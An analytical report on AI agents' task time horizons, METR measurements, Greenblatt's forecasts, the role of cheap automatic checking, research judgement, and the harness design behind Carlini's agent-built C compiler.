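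Greenblatt also predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on reasonably difficult tasks of this kind would be years to decades, assuming the agents could spend about what it would cost to have people do the same work. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times METR's latest figure of 27 hours. For the prediction to be right, the gap would have to have grown well beyond 20-fold, unless METR's new tasks are much harder for agents than the old ones.

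On the everyday work of AI companies, by contrast, horizons are shorter than on METR's suite. Greenblatt estimated that they were two or three times shorter on randomly chosen internal tasks. Naam's comparison suggests a much larger difference. Naam estimated the models' METR horizons from their scores on other benchmarks, and compared these estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

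Part of the disagreement may come from the different success rates, since Greenblatt was discussing 50% horizons. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as written. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length are like this, no agent can reach 80%. The METR figure in Naam's comparison is also an estimate, not a measurement by METR. But both Naam and Greenblatt find that agents do worse on ordinary company work than on METR's tasks, and Greenblatt thinks agents do far better on the kind of task that people choose for showcases.

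### Why the 90% horizon is so much shorter

Rearranging METR's formula gives the longest task that a model can complete at any chosen success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The expression in the first brackets is 1/4 for 80% and 1/9 for 90%. The result depends heavily on the slope. A slope of 0.6 roughly matches METR's estimates for Opus 4.6, but Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a steeper slope of about 0.86.

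| Success rate | METR's suite, slope 0.6 | METR's suite, slope 0.86 | Easily checked tasks, slope 0.6 | Easily checked tasks, slope 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 240 hours | 240 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 56 minutes | 6 hours | 19 hours |

The figures for easily checked tasks use Greenblatt's factor of 20. They also assume that success falls with task length at the same rate as on METR's suite, which nobody has established. But they agree with Greenblatt's expectation that the 90% horizon on such tasks would be hours or days, even when the 50% horizon was years.

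The 90% horizon is short because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty for AI. Some short tasks require something a model is bad at, so its success rate is well below 100% even on tasks much shorter than those it fails half the time. Greenblatt points out that "success rate" would be a more accurate term than "reliability", because most of the variation is between tasks and not between attempts at the same task. Running the agent again therefore helps less than one might expect. A company can discard an attempt that fails a check and try again, but this doesn't help with tasks the agent always fails.

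METR's data can't show exactly how short the 90% horizon is, because the fitted slope depends heavily on occasional failures at very easy tasks. When METR's analyst changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change had only improved its results. The failures on easy tasks had made the original curve's slope gentler, which raised the predicted success rate on the longest tasks. A single slope for all models predicted unseen results better than a separate slope for each, so the steeper columns in the table may be more accurate.

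The success rate also matters for the milestones, because Lifland and Jurkovic's early step of completing month-long projects requires 80% success. With a 50% horizon of 240 hours, agents would reach 80% only on projects of about 24 to 48 hours, well short of the 167 hours in a working month. Assuming the same slopes, they would need a 50% horizon of roughly five to ten months to reach 80% on month-long projects. Greenblatt's direct estimate for March 2026 ranged from one month to several years, so he could not have been confident that agents had reached even this early milestone.

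## Cheap checking, and how much of AI research allows it

An agent that often fails at one-day tasks can still finish a project that would take a person months if it notices most of its mistakes in time to repair them. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives this as the main reason agents do so well on easily checked tasks. So what the builds imply for AI research depends partly on how much of it agents can check in the same way.

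### The checking loop

An easily checked task has a cheap, automatic check and needs few new ideas. Greenblatt counts an idea as new if it is not already on the internet, so a task is also harder if it requires a trick that a few specialists know but have never published.

The agent starts with a test suite that it was given or wrote itself. It writes a first version of the program, runs the tests and reads the failures. Then it changes the code that seems responsible and runs the tests again, keeping the change if more of them pass. It can repeat this for days. The agent can also improve the tests as it works by adding cases it missed earlier. A harness can have several agents write tests separately, so that one agent's misunderstanding is less likely to end up in both the program and its tests.

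This works only if the tests take little time and compute to run and a good suite is not too hard to write. Each failure must also point to something the agent can fix without redesigning the whole program.

A rough calculation shows how much the loop can help. Suppose a project takes 1,000 steps, the agent makes a mistake on 1% of them, and any mistake that stays in the program ruins it. Without checks, the agent would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. Now suppose that tests catch 99% of the mistakes and the agent repairs all of those. The agent still makes mistakes at the same rate, but only one step in 10,000 leaves a lasting one, so it succeeds 90% of the time.

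Repairs can also introduce new faults. If each repair causes half a new fault on average, the agent needs two repairs for every original fault. If each causes 0.9 new faults, it needs ten, and if each causes more than one, the number of faults grows. Carlini's compiler, in which fixes kept breaking other things, may have come close to this point.

The loop works poorly for some software, even when tests are easy to run. Greenblatt's examples are algorithm-heavy programs and systems that run many processes at once. A bug in how two processes share data may appear only when both act at the same instant, so a program can pass a test a hundred times and still contain the bug. Much other software consists of many small tasks that an agent can do one at a time. Greenblatt thinks a central question is how often a worker has to understand the complex whole, and how often it can just keep improving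 the parts.

### Checks in training and checks during the work

Automatic checks make reinforcement learning cheap and let a company compare ways of training a model and keep the best. The trained model can also use them during a project to keep correcting its work for as long as someone pays for the tokens. Greenblatt says he had not properly accounted for automatic checks helping both during training and afterwards.

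He sorts tasks into three classes by who can check them:

- easily checked tasks, where both the developer and the agent can check the result
- tasks that the developer can score but the agent cannot easily check, such as predicting the outcome of an experiment when only the developer has the result
- tasks that are hard for anyone to check, such as proposing a research programme that would take a year to pay off.

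Greenblatt's impression is that agents perform much worse when they cannot check their own work, and that the further drop when the developer cannot score it either is far smaller. If he is right, a company could not make agents as good at research as they are at building compilers just by adding automatically scored research problems to their training. It would also have to give them a way to check their research while they do it.

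One set of benchmark results fits this view. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined: Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, METR's time horizons and an index of maths benchmarks. It found no speed-up on the fourth, WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML is scored automatically, but five attempts give a model little chance to improve its code through repeated testing.

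Epoch AI suggests a different explanation, that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. It also had little data for detecting a change of pace, with only about a year of WeirdML results from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### Greenblatt's argument for earlier dates

In April 2026 Greenblatt gave four reasons why the results on easily checked tasks had shortened his forecasts. Agents had done more than he expected, so they were probably more capable in general than he had thought. On these tasks, each doubling of the time horizon seemed to come more easily than the last. Agents this good at such tasks might speed up AI research. And current models could probably already do more with better harnesses.

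Agents surprised Cotra as well as Greenblatt. On 14 January, when the longest 50% horizon on METR's suite was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a four in five chance that it would be below 40 hours. By early March METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

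But a forecaster can be surprised because he misjudged the tasks rather than the models. When Greenblatt raised his factor for easily checked tasks from 4 to 20, he was mainly correcting his view of how much easy checking helps. He was also surprised that several new models in a row beat his expectations on benchmarks and in other ways, which is better evidence of general ability. Cotra's surprise looks smaller now than it did in March, because METR's latest figure of up to 27 hours is close to her January median. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, though, since METR measured its figure on new and harder tasks.

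The claim that doublings get easier follows from how the loop works. In the 1,000-step example, an agent whose tests caught 98% of its mistakes would have a 50% chance of finishing a project of about 3,500 steps. At 99% the length would be 6,900 steps, and at 99.5% it would be 13,900. Each doubling needs half as large an improvement in checking as the one before, and an agent that caught and repaired every mistake could work on a project of any length. Forecasters call such growth *superexponential* because the doubling time keeps shrinking. Greenblatt believes that agents are well into this phase on easily checked tasks, and that it began somewhat earlier than he had expected.

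Smaller improvements are not necessarily easier, though. Going from 99% to 99.5% may take as much work as going from 98% to 99%, because the remaining mistakes are the ones the tests are worst at catching. Bun's test suite ran more than a million checks and still missed 19 regressions.

The published trends also don't show doublings getting easier. Fithian found that for tasks that take humans more than 30 minutes, each doubling of that time adds about the same difficulty for AI. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of its measures, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a specific date, and tested how well each predicted later results. On the three measures that sped up, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a shallower one for other models. Epoch AI plotted METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, so for that measure the fit means a single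 change to a shorter, constant doubling time. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not rule them out. Greenblatt estimates that horizons on METR's suite doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025. METR's figure for November 2026 is 3.6 months, so the doubling time on that suite shows no sign of shrinking.

*METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth in time horizons to rising spending on reinforcement learning, which started from a small base. On this account, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026, and growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. Growth had not slowed by November, when horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year.

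All these figures come from METR's tasks and other benchmarks, whereas Greenblatt's claim is about tasks that are easy to check, which helps an agent recover from mistakes. Nobody has published a series of time horizons for those tasks. His claim may be true, but the evidence for it is a handful of large projects and a plausible mechanism.

Greenblatt is less sure how much these abilities will speed up AI research. As he understands it, much of the progress in AI comes from fairly uninteresting research that needs few clever ideas, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgement would speed it up a lot. With moderately better judgement, agents might resemble such engineers. People would still supply ideas, but the agents could do months of work on large parts of a project by themselves. In his deliberately extreme example, AI does easily checked tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly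 than people, and everything else only as well as it does today. He thinks research would then speed up massively, and perhaps advance quite differently from how it does now.

If agents are very good only at easily checked tasks, he expects by default only a moderate speed-up before some other part of the work holds the company back. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that even a vast number of small, cheap experiments might miss important algorithms, because much progress may depend on ones that work only at new, larger scales of training.

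Davidson also sees evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the limits are not yet tight. Davidson reads the report as showing that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of compute cancelling the gain. Outsiders cannot examine most of the basis for this reading, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

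Greenblatt's remaining reason is that he expects better harnesses to help. Relatively basic ones were not enough for the largest tasks, but a moderately sophisticated one was. Companies could also train models to work better inside such harnesses, for example by writing clearer instructions for other agents. He thinks harnesses matter most for very large tasks, roughly those that would fill at least a third of the text a model can take in at once. He expects only a moderate gain on METR's suite because he thinks the models lack the ability to do much of what remains. His results changed little when he varied his prompts and harness settings, which suggests that more tuning may not improve results much once a harness is good enough.

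### The argument that the successes are narrow

Sceptics can accept that all the builds are real. They argue that these successes are weak evidence about AI research, because agents have succeeded on work that is easy to check and most AI research is not.

The published results support the claim about where agents have succeeded. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found a speed-up mostly cover programming and maths, which companies have deliberately targeted and where they can check answers automatically. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example.

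But part of this pattern would appear even if agents were equally good at everything. A company can announce that an agent's compiler builds Linux, and outsiders can confirm it. If an agent chose a good direction for research, there might be nothing comparable to show for months. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that benchmarks have the same bias, since they mainly cover software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. A shortage of published successes in research is therefore only weak evidence that agents are bad at it, and finding out requires giving them research to do.

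The sceptics' conclusion also depends on how far success on tidy tasks carries over to untidy ones. Results on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, suggest that it may not carry over well. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval while the economic effects of AI remained muted. It attributes this gap to automatic scoring, which, as Naam also argues, favours tidy tasks. Slow adoption could also explain the gap, because companies need time to reorganise their work around a new tool.

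Like the sceptics, Greenblatt thinks that judgement transfers poorly between fields at present. He also thinks it is improving considerably more slowly than agents' general abilities. He tentatively suggests that, outside the fields where companies do a lot of reinforcement learning, judgement comes mainly from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of text. He estimates that pretraining improves two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If so, practising on code with tests would do little to help agents choose experiments.

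### Sorting AI research by how cheaply agents can check it

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research goes through the main activities in AI research, which lets us examine whether most of it lacks checks that take little time or money.

| Research work | Cheap check? | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fast implementations of a precisely described experiment or model design | yes, at small scale | whether the code is also correct and fast at full scale |
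| Well-specified internal tools | mostly | whether researchers need the tool |
| Experiments with prompts and harnesses | yes, if a good, cheap benchmark exists | which changes are worth trying |
| Very small training experiments | often | whether the result holds for larger models |
| Training environments and data | unclear | how much harm flawed examples do |
| Speeding up full-scale training runs | no, because each check needs an expensive run | whether the change makes the model slightly worse |
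| Choosing ideas and interpreting results | no | almost everything |

Writing optimised implementations is the AI research task most like building a C compiler. A researcher describes an experiment exactly, and the agent writes a fast version and compares its output at small scale with that of a slow version known to be correct. Greenblatt thinks this could be quite valuable, because it would let companies use model designs that are now too awkward to program, and mix different types of chip.

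METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a task that was similarly easy to check. Participants had to make a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further, run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This pilot compared people using the two models, so it does not show what either model could have done alone. It does suggest that AI help is improving quickly on at least one research task with a simple score.

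Internal tools are also easy to check when someone can say exactly what they should do, but the check may cover less than it seems to. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report in which OpenAI and academic partners found that agents could update and speed up ageing scientific programs. Much of the human work then moved from writing code to verifying the results. Judging whether a program's answers make sense requires an understanding of the science, while its speed is easy to measure.

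Training environments are harder to classify. An environment is a task, with a way of scoring it, that a model practises on during reinforcement learning. An agent can easily test whether the environment runs, but testing whether the scoring rewards the right behaviour is harder. Greenblatt does not know how bad it would be if a fairly large share of a company's environments were quite flawed. Agents could produce environments in bulk if models learned well despite the flaws. But if models learned the wrong behaviour, people would have to inspect the environments, and automation would save less time. He is similarly unsure about collecting and processing data.

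The loop mostly can't be used for large training runs, even when the work itself is programming. For example, companies can speed up training by letting some chips continue with a slightly out-of-date copy of the model instead of waiting for the others. An agent can measure the speedup fairly quickly, but the company may have to pay for a long run to find out whether the model ends up worse. An agent can't make a thousand small changes if it has to test each one that way.

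The expense affects training too. Suppose a realistic research task uses $10,000 of compute. A thousand practice attempts would cost $10 million, whereas a thousand runs of an ordinary test suite might cost a few dollars. Greenblatt thinks that agents could learn some of what they need from cheaper tasks, and that companies could afford some practice on expensive ones. But an agent would need judgement as good as the best researchers' to use costly experiments as efficiently as they do, and in April he thought this was at least several years away at the current rate of progress. He added that agents might speed up research a great deal without being that efficient.

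OpenAI used Epoch AI's taxonomy to sort the output of its own researchers' coding agents and found that in January most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning still accounted for a minimal share. We would expect this pattern if researchers delegated the work that is easiest to check. However, the data measure tokens rather than importance, so a one-sentence decision to abandon a project would count for very little even if it affected a year of work.

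The success rates fit the sorting less neatly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's later finding that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks involving complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model. If only ease of checking mattered, we might expect the programming to go better than the monitoring. Chan and colleagues describe monitoring a large run as particularly tricky because it involves rules of thumb and quick interventions. Perhaps most of the checks that OpenAI's researchers delegate are simpler, such as noticing that a run has crashed. Inference code may also be expensive to test, since it has to run quickly on many machines at once. We cannot distinguish between these explanations without knowing how long and difficult the tasks were.

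Agents also completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. So they can succeed at more than compilers and ports, although many of the research tasks may also have been easy to check.

Greenblatt concludes, though not very confidently, that not much of today's AI research is straightforwardly easy to check. Nobody has measured the share. The sceptics therefore seem to be right about most current research, but a good deal of it lies between the extremes, and the share that is easy to check can change. A company that found a small experiment that reliably predicted the results of a large, expensive one could have agents do that research in a loop. Greenblatt also expects further improvements in AI to help a lot where the score is imperfect but a better score usually means better work.

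### The same setup on software and on research

Greenblatt also gave a hard AI research task to the setup that had done 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on his software projects. In his Redwood Research post, he estimates that it made as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. If that means three to six working days, the agents got roughly 10 to 80 times as far on the software.

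Greenblatt chose the research task as an easily verified piece of AI research, so a lack of checks cannot explain the difference. The task was hard because people had already optimised what he asked the agents to improve. According to Greenblatt, the agents were not very good at finding promising ideas, choosing between them or deciding how long to spend on each. They spent most of their time on small adjustments. They also used a lot of compute and waited for many runs to finish, which he thinks better prompts could partly fix.

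This complicates the sceptics' argument, because it suggests that easy checks are not enough. On the software projects, the agents always had an obvious next step, such as adding a missing feature or fixing a failed test. On the research task, they could tell from the score that an idea had failed, but not what to try instead. A company that found easy checks for more of its research might therefore still need people to supply the ideas.

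In the software builds, the agents wrote low-quality code and tended to treat the work as finished before attempting any serious improvement. Greenblatt expects that 15 minutes of human advice every day or so could help a great deal, since the agents often made mistakes that were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project. The agents could still fix most of these problems by continuing to work.

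Greenblatt also tried to automate some small AI safety projects, with results somewhere between the two. The agents completed relatively straightforward work that would have taken a person without AI between a day and a few weeks. The biggest obstacle was poor judgement. The agents made somewhat bad choices, or thought a result was good when it was not. He often compensated by having them do the project much more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work. This is practical when each extra experiment needs little compute, but much less so when it needs a large training run.

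These comparisons help show what held the agents back, but the numbers are weak evidence. The research task and the software projects are all secret, and Greenblatt wrote much of the setup, chose the tasks and judged the results. There was only one research task, and a less thoroughly optimised one might have gone much better. He also used models from early 2026, and METR's pilot suggests that newer models already give people considerably more help with at least one optimisation task.

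## Work that nothing checks quickly

Greenblatt's agents made little progress on his research task, even though they could score every attempt, because they were poor at choosing what to try. This report calls that ability *judgement*, meaning the ability to make good choices about aims, designs and ideas when there is no quick way to check them. Researchers often call it taste.

Suppose a company can run only one of two large training experiments. The researcher who chooses between them will wait weeks for the result, and will probably never learn what the other experiment would have shown. The result is also a poor guide to whether the choice was good, since a sensible choice can turn out badly. A programmer fixing a bug, by contrast, can rerun a failing test and know within seconds whether the change worked.

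Engineers make similar choices. An engineer might notice that a program that passes all its tests keeps the same data in two separate places. The program works today, but a year from now someone may update one copy and forget the other. The engineer has to use judgement to decide that the design will be hard to maintain, because nobody can confirm it until people try to change the program.

Both decisions eventually turn out well or badly, so they differ from compiling Linux only in degree. But the outcome is known too late to be much use in training or during a project.

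If the skills behind the builds carry over to judgement, each new model that writes better compilers should also make these choices better. A large gap between the two abilities today would be weak evidence about 2028 if the gap were closing quickly. Forecasts therefore depend more on how fast the gap is changing than on its current size, but most of the published evidence is about its current size.

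### Patches that pass their tests

Judgement about code is easier to study than judgement about research, because the maintainers of open-source projects decide every week which changes to accept. In March 2026 METR published a comparison of maintainers' decisions with automatic test results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real issues in open-source projects. A model writes a patch, or proposed change to the code, and succeeds if the patched program passes the benchmark's tests.

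METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

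Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader.

Only part of this gap comes from poor judgement. The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, failures that better tests might have caught. They rejected others because the code was verbose or did not follow the project's standards. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR thinks better prompting could probably solve many of these problems, and does not claim to have found a fundamental limit.

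The comparison is much weaker evidence about the trend. Scores from the automatic grader rose 9.6 points a year faster than scores from maintainers, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. That result is compatible with the gap growing, shrinking or staying the same. The newest model in the comparison is also more than a year old.

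The small size of METR's tasks limits what we can infer about builds. The human patches in its sample changed about 17 lines on average. A clumsy choice in a patch of that size does little harm, but in a program of 100,000 lines it can make every later change harder. Such choices may be why fixes by Carlini's agents kept breaking the compiler. If so, METR's comparison understates how much judgement matters in a large project.

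METR has seen the same pattern outside SWE-bench. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work in the notes to its time horizons, and reports that agents do worse on messier tasks. Their performance also drops substantially when their work is scored holistically rather than by an algorithm.

### Research that people have to grade

METR (2026) tested one model on both kinds of work. In June it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR also gave it a more open-ended research task, on which it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Since the same model did both, a difference in general ability cannot explain the contrast. But METR describes only one open-ended task, and its summary gives no human result for comparison.

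Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, improved most clearly on tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on these tasks, mainly because of its results on a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed it off.

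In November METR tried to measure judgement more directly. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, which is close to work that METR's own staff do, and METR's researchers scored the designs. An evaluation can run without errors and still measure nothing of interest. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments.

Accounts of the first result differ. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article says METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, but also quotes METR's own rating, which puts newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 at "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's rating is the better guide, partly because it compares models over time. It suggests that models have improved considerably at designing evaluations and are now about good enough to be worth considering. This fits Kinniment and colleagues'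 overall finding that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, while on coding and optimisation tasks they already match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

On the philosophical arguments, models fell short of people. METR (2026) had probably used a similar test in September, when one of the five tasks in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 came from a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. The ratings let a developer score a model's opinion of an argument automatically, even though no program can work out how good the argument is. But a model can lose marks for disagreeing with raters who are wrong. Philosophy is also very different from choosing experiments, so a low score there is stronger evidence against a broad transfer of skill from coding than against a narrower transfer to research.

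Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-wrote the critique of Google's operating-system demonstration, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work. His view is consistent with the critique, which accepted that agents can work for very long periods, because an agent can run for a long time and still make poor choices on an open-ended task.

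### Questions of taste with known answers

One preliminary result suggests that models may already be good at some kinds of judgement. The AI Futures Project reported in its August update that P-Zero Research had tested research taste using questions with checkable answers, and found Claude Opus 5 at parity with "expert humans". One of the project's forecasters had expected taste to take longer, so he took this as a sign that human-level coding might also be nearer than he had thought.

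If somebody already knows the answer to a question about taste, they can check a model's answer even though the model can't test it. Greenblatt thinks models are much weaker when they can't test their answers, but P-Zero Research's finding suggests that they can still match experts on some of these questions.

It is less clear that AI systems could choose a research programme equally well. Questions with known answers leave out choices whose results nobody has seen yet, including risky projects that take a year to produce results. Matching experts is also a lower standard than matching the best researchers. After seeing the same preliminary results, Lifland raised his estimate of how valuable the best researchers' taste is, from 3.7 to 4 times that of a median researcher. If he is right, a company whose AI chose experiments as well as a typical expert would still lose a lot by letting its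 best researchers go.

A company can also train a model on questions with known answers, so the model might reach parity on such questions by practising on similar ones, not through anything it learned by coding. That would still be progress towards automated research, but it would not have been predictable from the builds.

### Progress that a pass mark hides

Some of the gap may only reflect how people score the work. When a researcher asks each new model for an experiment design, each design could be closer to usable than the last. But if every design still needs major changes, the researcher may conclude that models are not improving.

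One AI safety researcher illustrated this by asking 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety via debate. In that experiment, a small neural network, the judge, learns to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. Two debaters then take turns revealing pixels of an image, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both choose their moves by searching through ways the game could continue. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and gave each model three attempts.

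GPT-3 soon lost track of the task. GPT-3.5 could define the digit classifier but made other errors, such as failing to train the judge on only a few pixels. GPT-4 Turbo left empty functions in place of the hardest parts. One of o1's three attempts contained a real search and debate. GPT-4.1 and o3 produced code that looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying debater cooperate with its opponent. From GPT-5 onwards, most attempts substantially reproduced the experiment, including all three of GPT-5.6's.

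Almost every reproduction attempted before GPT-5 was incorrect, so the ability seems to arrive all at once if we measure only correctness. But models had been meeting more of the requirements since GPT-3.5, about three years before the correctness results changed.

Arithmetic explains the jump. Suppose a model meets each of the 14 requirements with the same probability, independently of the others. At 70%, it meets almost ten on average but meets all 14 less than 1% of the time. Its chance of meeting all 14 rises to 23% at 90%, about half at 95%, and 87% at 99%. Most of the improvement on individual requirements therefore happens while the pass rate for all 14 is still close to zero. In practice a model's errors are correlated, which makes the jump less steep but doesn't eliminate it.

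The same researcher also concludes that some work may look impossible to check today because models are still too bad at it. In 2023, the attempts at this task were so far from correct that a checker could hardly have told them apart, and the task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning. Once models could produce partial solutions, the list of 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones.

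This is a good argument against treating a run of failures as proof of no progress, but it is weaker evidence that judgement is improving. The models were copying a published experiment, so its designers had already made the important choices. In that respect the task resembles the builds. Later models may also have seen more discussion of the paper in training. The researcher could write the 14 requirements only because the right answer was known, and nobody can write such a list for research that has not been done.

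In METR's comparison of patches, maintainers accepted a barely larger share from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Most of that improvement would not show up in the acceptance rate alone.

Partial credit can also mislead. A model could meet 13 of 14 requirements every time and never meet the last. Its average score would be 93%, but it would keep failing the task until it could meet that last requirement. This could happen in research if the missing requirement is a good idea or a correct reading of the main result. A report that gets everything right except its key finding may score 80% and be worth very little. So a high average makes eventual success more likely only if models are also improving on the requirements they fail most often.

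### How to tell slow progress from none

The most useful result would be scores for successive models on the same judgement tasks, with partial credit and a separate score for each part of the work. Graders should not know whether a person or a model produced each answer, or which model. If the weakest part improved with every generation, we could conclude that progress was slow but real. If the total score rose while the scores for choosing ideas and interpreting results stayed flat, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

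Such a series would need many tasks. Suppose a test asks models to choose the better of two research proposals, and one model agrees with experts 60% of the time while another agrees 55% of the time. The test would need roughly 800 expert-labeled pairs for that difference to reach two standard errors, assuming the models' mistakes are independent. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

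To test how easy designs are to maintain, researchers could take programs that different models wrote from the same specification and have the same agent add features to each that were not in the specification. If newer models had better judgement about design, their programs should need less work to extend and break less often. Measuring the work and breakage would replace a maintainer's opinion, although it would cover only the changes the researchers thought to request.

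Even a clear upward trend in research judgement would not show that coding skill had carried over to it. The studies so far compare released models, which differ in their pretraining, their reinforcement learning and much else. To isolate transfer, a company could take a single pretrained model, train one copy by reinforcement learning on code with tests, and compare its judgement with the original's. The comparison would have to account for other effects of reinforcement learning, which also makes a model better at following instructions and working through a problem. If the trained copy still chose better experiments after that adjustment, success in builds would be evidence of progress in research judgement. If judgement improved only when the company started from a better pretrained model, Greenblatt's tentative view that it comes mainly from pretraining would look right, and forecasters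 could infer little from a better AI-built compiler about when AI will be able to direct research.

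## What people supplied: harnesses and the division of work

Building a compiler or a browser requires many choices that nothing checks quickly, and agents often make such choices badly. In this year's builds, people made some of them in advance. Carlini and Lin describe their work before and between runs in enough detail to show how much of the engineering they did themselves.

| What people supplied | C compiler | Browser |
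|---|---|---|
| Target | a compiler that could build Linux, with part of the internal design | a browser engine, at first without JavaScript |
| Ways to check the work | existing test suites, build scripts for real programs, new tests for Claude's mistakes | web specifications, correct images, enforced time limits |
| Feedback | short messages, searchable logs, quick runs on a sample of tests | written reports from each worker to its planner |
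| Rules for sharing work | files that reserve a task, some specialist roles | a hierarchy of planners and workers |
| Help when agents got stuck | GCC as a reference, stricter checks on changes | new harness designs and rewritten instructions |

The loop that restarted Claude was a few lines long. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and feedback around it. He looked for good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, and watched for mistakes that the tests missed so he could write new tests. Near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter automatic checks on every change.

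Carlini also designed the test output around Claude's weaknesses. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. Each error appeared on a single line with the word ERROR for easy searching. Claude also can't tell how much time has passed and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent had its own sample, which stayed the same on every run so that the agent could see when it had broken something. Because the samples differed, the agents together still covered everything.

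An agent reserved a task by saving a small text file, named after the task, in a shared folder. If two agents tried to reserve the same task, the version-control system forced the second to pick another. No agent was in charge, and most took the next most obvious problem. Carlini gave a few agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design from a Rust programmer's point of view.

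### How 16 agents got stuck on one bug

While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different small open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and tried to get it to compile.

This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel has a very large number of files, but compiling it was a single task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote each other's changes, so having more agents didn't help.

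Carlini got them making progress again by using GCC, which already compiles Linux correctly. He wrote a new test that used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler to compile the rest. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled its files correctly. If the kernel broke, the problem was in those files, and the test could narrow it down by recompiling some of them with GCC and trying again.

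To see why this divides the work, suppose the kernel has 2,000 files and Claude's compiler gets 10 of them wrong. If it compiles all 2,000, every build fails, probably at the same place. If each agent tests the compiler on 100 random files, there is about a 60% chance that the sample includes none of the 10 and a 32% chance that it includes exactly one. An agent with one of them can find it in about seven more builds by halving the set each time. Agents with different samples will usually find different bugs.

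Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair. To find these pairs, the project also needed *delta debugging*, which repeatedly removes parts of a failing combination until only the parts that cause the failure are left.

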